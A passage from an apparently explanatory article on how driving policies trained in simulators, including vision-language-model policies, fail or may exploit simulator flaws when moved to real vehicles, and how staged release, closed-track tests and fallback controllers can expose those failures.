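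A third Munich failure is harder to classify. The lighter car slowed reliably for one construction barrier but approached the next too fast. The paper treats this as a limit on how freely the policy plans around its waypoints. The researchers could test whether the simulator was at fault by rebuilding both barriers in it and checking whether the policy again approached the second too fast.

In Madison, 11 of DriveVLM-RL's 60 trials failed, and the paper does not explain each failure. The camera map could account for many of them, but there is not enough information to tell. A second policy, VLM-RL, passed the parked vehicle in only 5 of 20 trials and handled the stop sign in 2. Huang and colleagues blame its simpler reward, which would make this a reward flaw rather than an exploit of the simulator. But they trained each transferred policy only once, so part of the gap between the two policies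 may come from differences between training runs.

Unfamiliarity also explains why DriveVLM-RL completed at most 10 per cent of routes in four CARLA towns it had not trained in, whether it used the perfect map or the camera map. The van's success on two simple streets is therefore weak evidence of how it would drive elsewhere.

One version of Czechmanowski and colleagues' race-car policy set the wheel speed directly and crashed on the real track. It is the best candidate for an exploit on a real vehicle, but it exploited the simulator only if sudden changes in speed made its simulated laps faster, and the published comparison does not show whether they did.

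### How an exploit would fail

The policy that takes the 3.6-metre turn at 10 metres per second needs nearly three times the grip of dry tyres. The real car is a metre off its planned path after a third of a second, before a safety driver can react. Following a virtual car does not help, because the virtual car completes the turn and pauses only when the real car falls behind along the path, not when it slides sideways. Steinecker and colleagues suggest resetting the virtual car's position when the sideways error grows too large, but by then the real car's tyres are already sliding.

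None of the three university tests could have revealed this exploit. The 2025 route used a human driver's speeds. In the 2026 tests, the simulated car could not exceed a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s², and the real cars peaked at 2.2 m/s². The van in Madison, at 15 km/h with its wheels turned as far as they go, would reach only 3.8 m/s². These are sensible precautions, and the Munich limits also remove the exploit from training. But a low speed cap that applies only during testing leaves the exploit undetected until someone raises the cap.

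A policy that has learned to exploit simulated traffic may fail on a real road without crashing. Suppose it merges at 8 m/s, 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. If the driver behind takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 5 metres and the driver must brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. The policy completes its merge and the safety driver has no reason to intervene, so the log records a success. Developers therefore need to record how hard the cars behind brake, as well as interventions and collisions. The university tests could not measure this braking because none of them had a car behind.

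A policy that depends on a cue found only in rendered images may drive towards a hazard as if the road were clear, which looks like a perception error from outside. The Munich group's comparison of its two cars suggests a way to distinguish the two faults. On a simple 1.8 km route, the group replaced the map from the sensors with one from accurate survey data. The average difference in speed between the cars fell from 0.32 to 0.15 metres per second, so differences in perception accounted for about half of it. A policy that fails with the sensor map but drives correctly with the survey map probably has a perception problem. If it fails with both, the fault lies in the policy or the control of the car.

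### Releasing a policy in stages

Developers can give a policy control gradually. In shadow mode, a person drives while the policy calculates what it would do. The policy then drives on a closed track, and later on public roads with a safety driver.

| Stage | Artefacts it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Missing visual cues, impossible cornering speeds, wrong priority rules | How the car and other drivers respond to the policy |
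| Closed track | Missing tyre slip and steering delay, traffic that reacts too fast | Ordinary drivers' habits, situations that nobody staged |
| Supervised driving | Conventions that only copies of the policy share, unfamiliar roads | Rare crashes, what would have followed an intervention |

Shadow mode is more useful if software checks the policy's proposals. The software can flag any bend that the policy would take too fast for the tyres. At junctions, developers can count how often the policy would have given way on a main road when the human driver rightly went first, a mistake the Tartu policies often made. The test in Madison with recorded images was a simple version of this stage. Shadow mode cannot show what would happen after the policy's own mistakes, because the human's driving determines every situation the policy faces.

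Suspected exploits are best tested on a closed track. Approaching a wet bend a little faster each time can show whether the policy learned to corner in a simulator that left out tyre slip. To test cut-ins, the driver of a second car can wait a second before braking, with enough room to keep the test safe. A red light beside an empty oncoming lane can show whether the policy has learned to drive round stop lines. The track tests must eventually include the speeds that the policy will use on the road, or the grip test will be as uninformative as the van's.

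When a safety driver intervenes on a public road, nobody knows whether the car would have stopped by itself, and replaying the moment in the training simulator reintroduces the flaw in question. Estimating a crash rate also takes as much driving on the road as in simulation. For example, driving 17.3 km without a crash rules out only rates above about one per 6 km, with 95 per cent confidence.

Whenever the policy is driving, a fallback controller should take over if a simple check fails. The van's safety software brakes if the camera or the vehicle's data connection fails, or if the van leaves a permitted area or strays more than 0.8 metres from the lane centre. The lane check uses the same camera map as the policy, so an error in the map could cause errors in both. A check based on lidar or precise satellite positioning would be more independent.

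The fallback also has to suit the speed. In an emergency, the published code straightens the wheels and brakes fully. With braking of 8 m/s², the van stops from 15 km/h in about 1.1 metres, so going straight in a bend hardly matters. From 50 km/h it would travel 12 metres and could leave its lane, so developers have to test the fallback again each time they raise the speed limit. They also have to count every takeover by the fallback as a failure of the policy, even if the trip ends safely.
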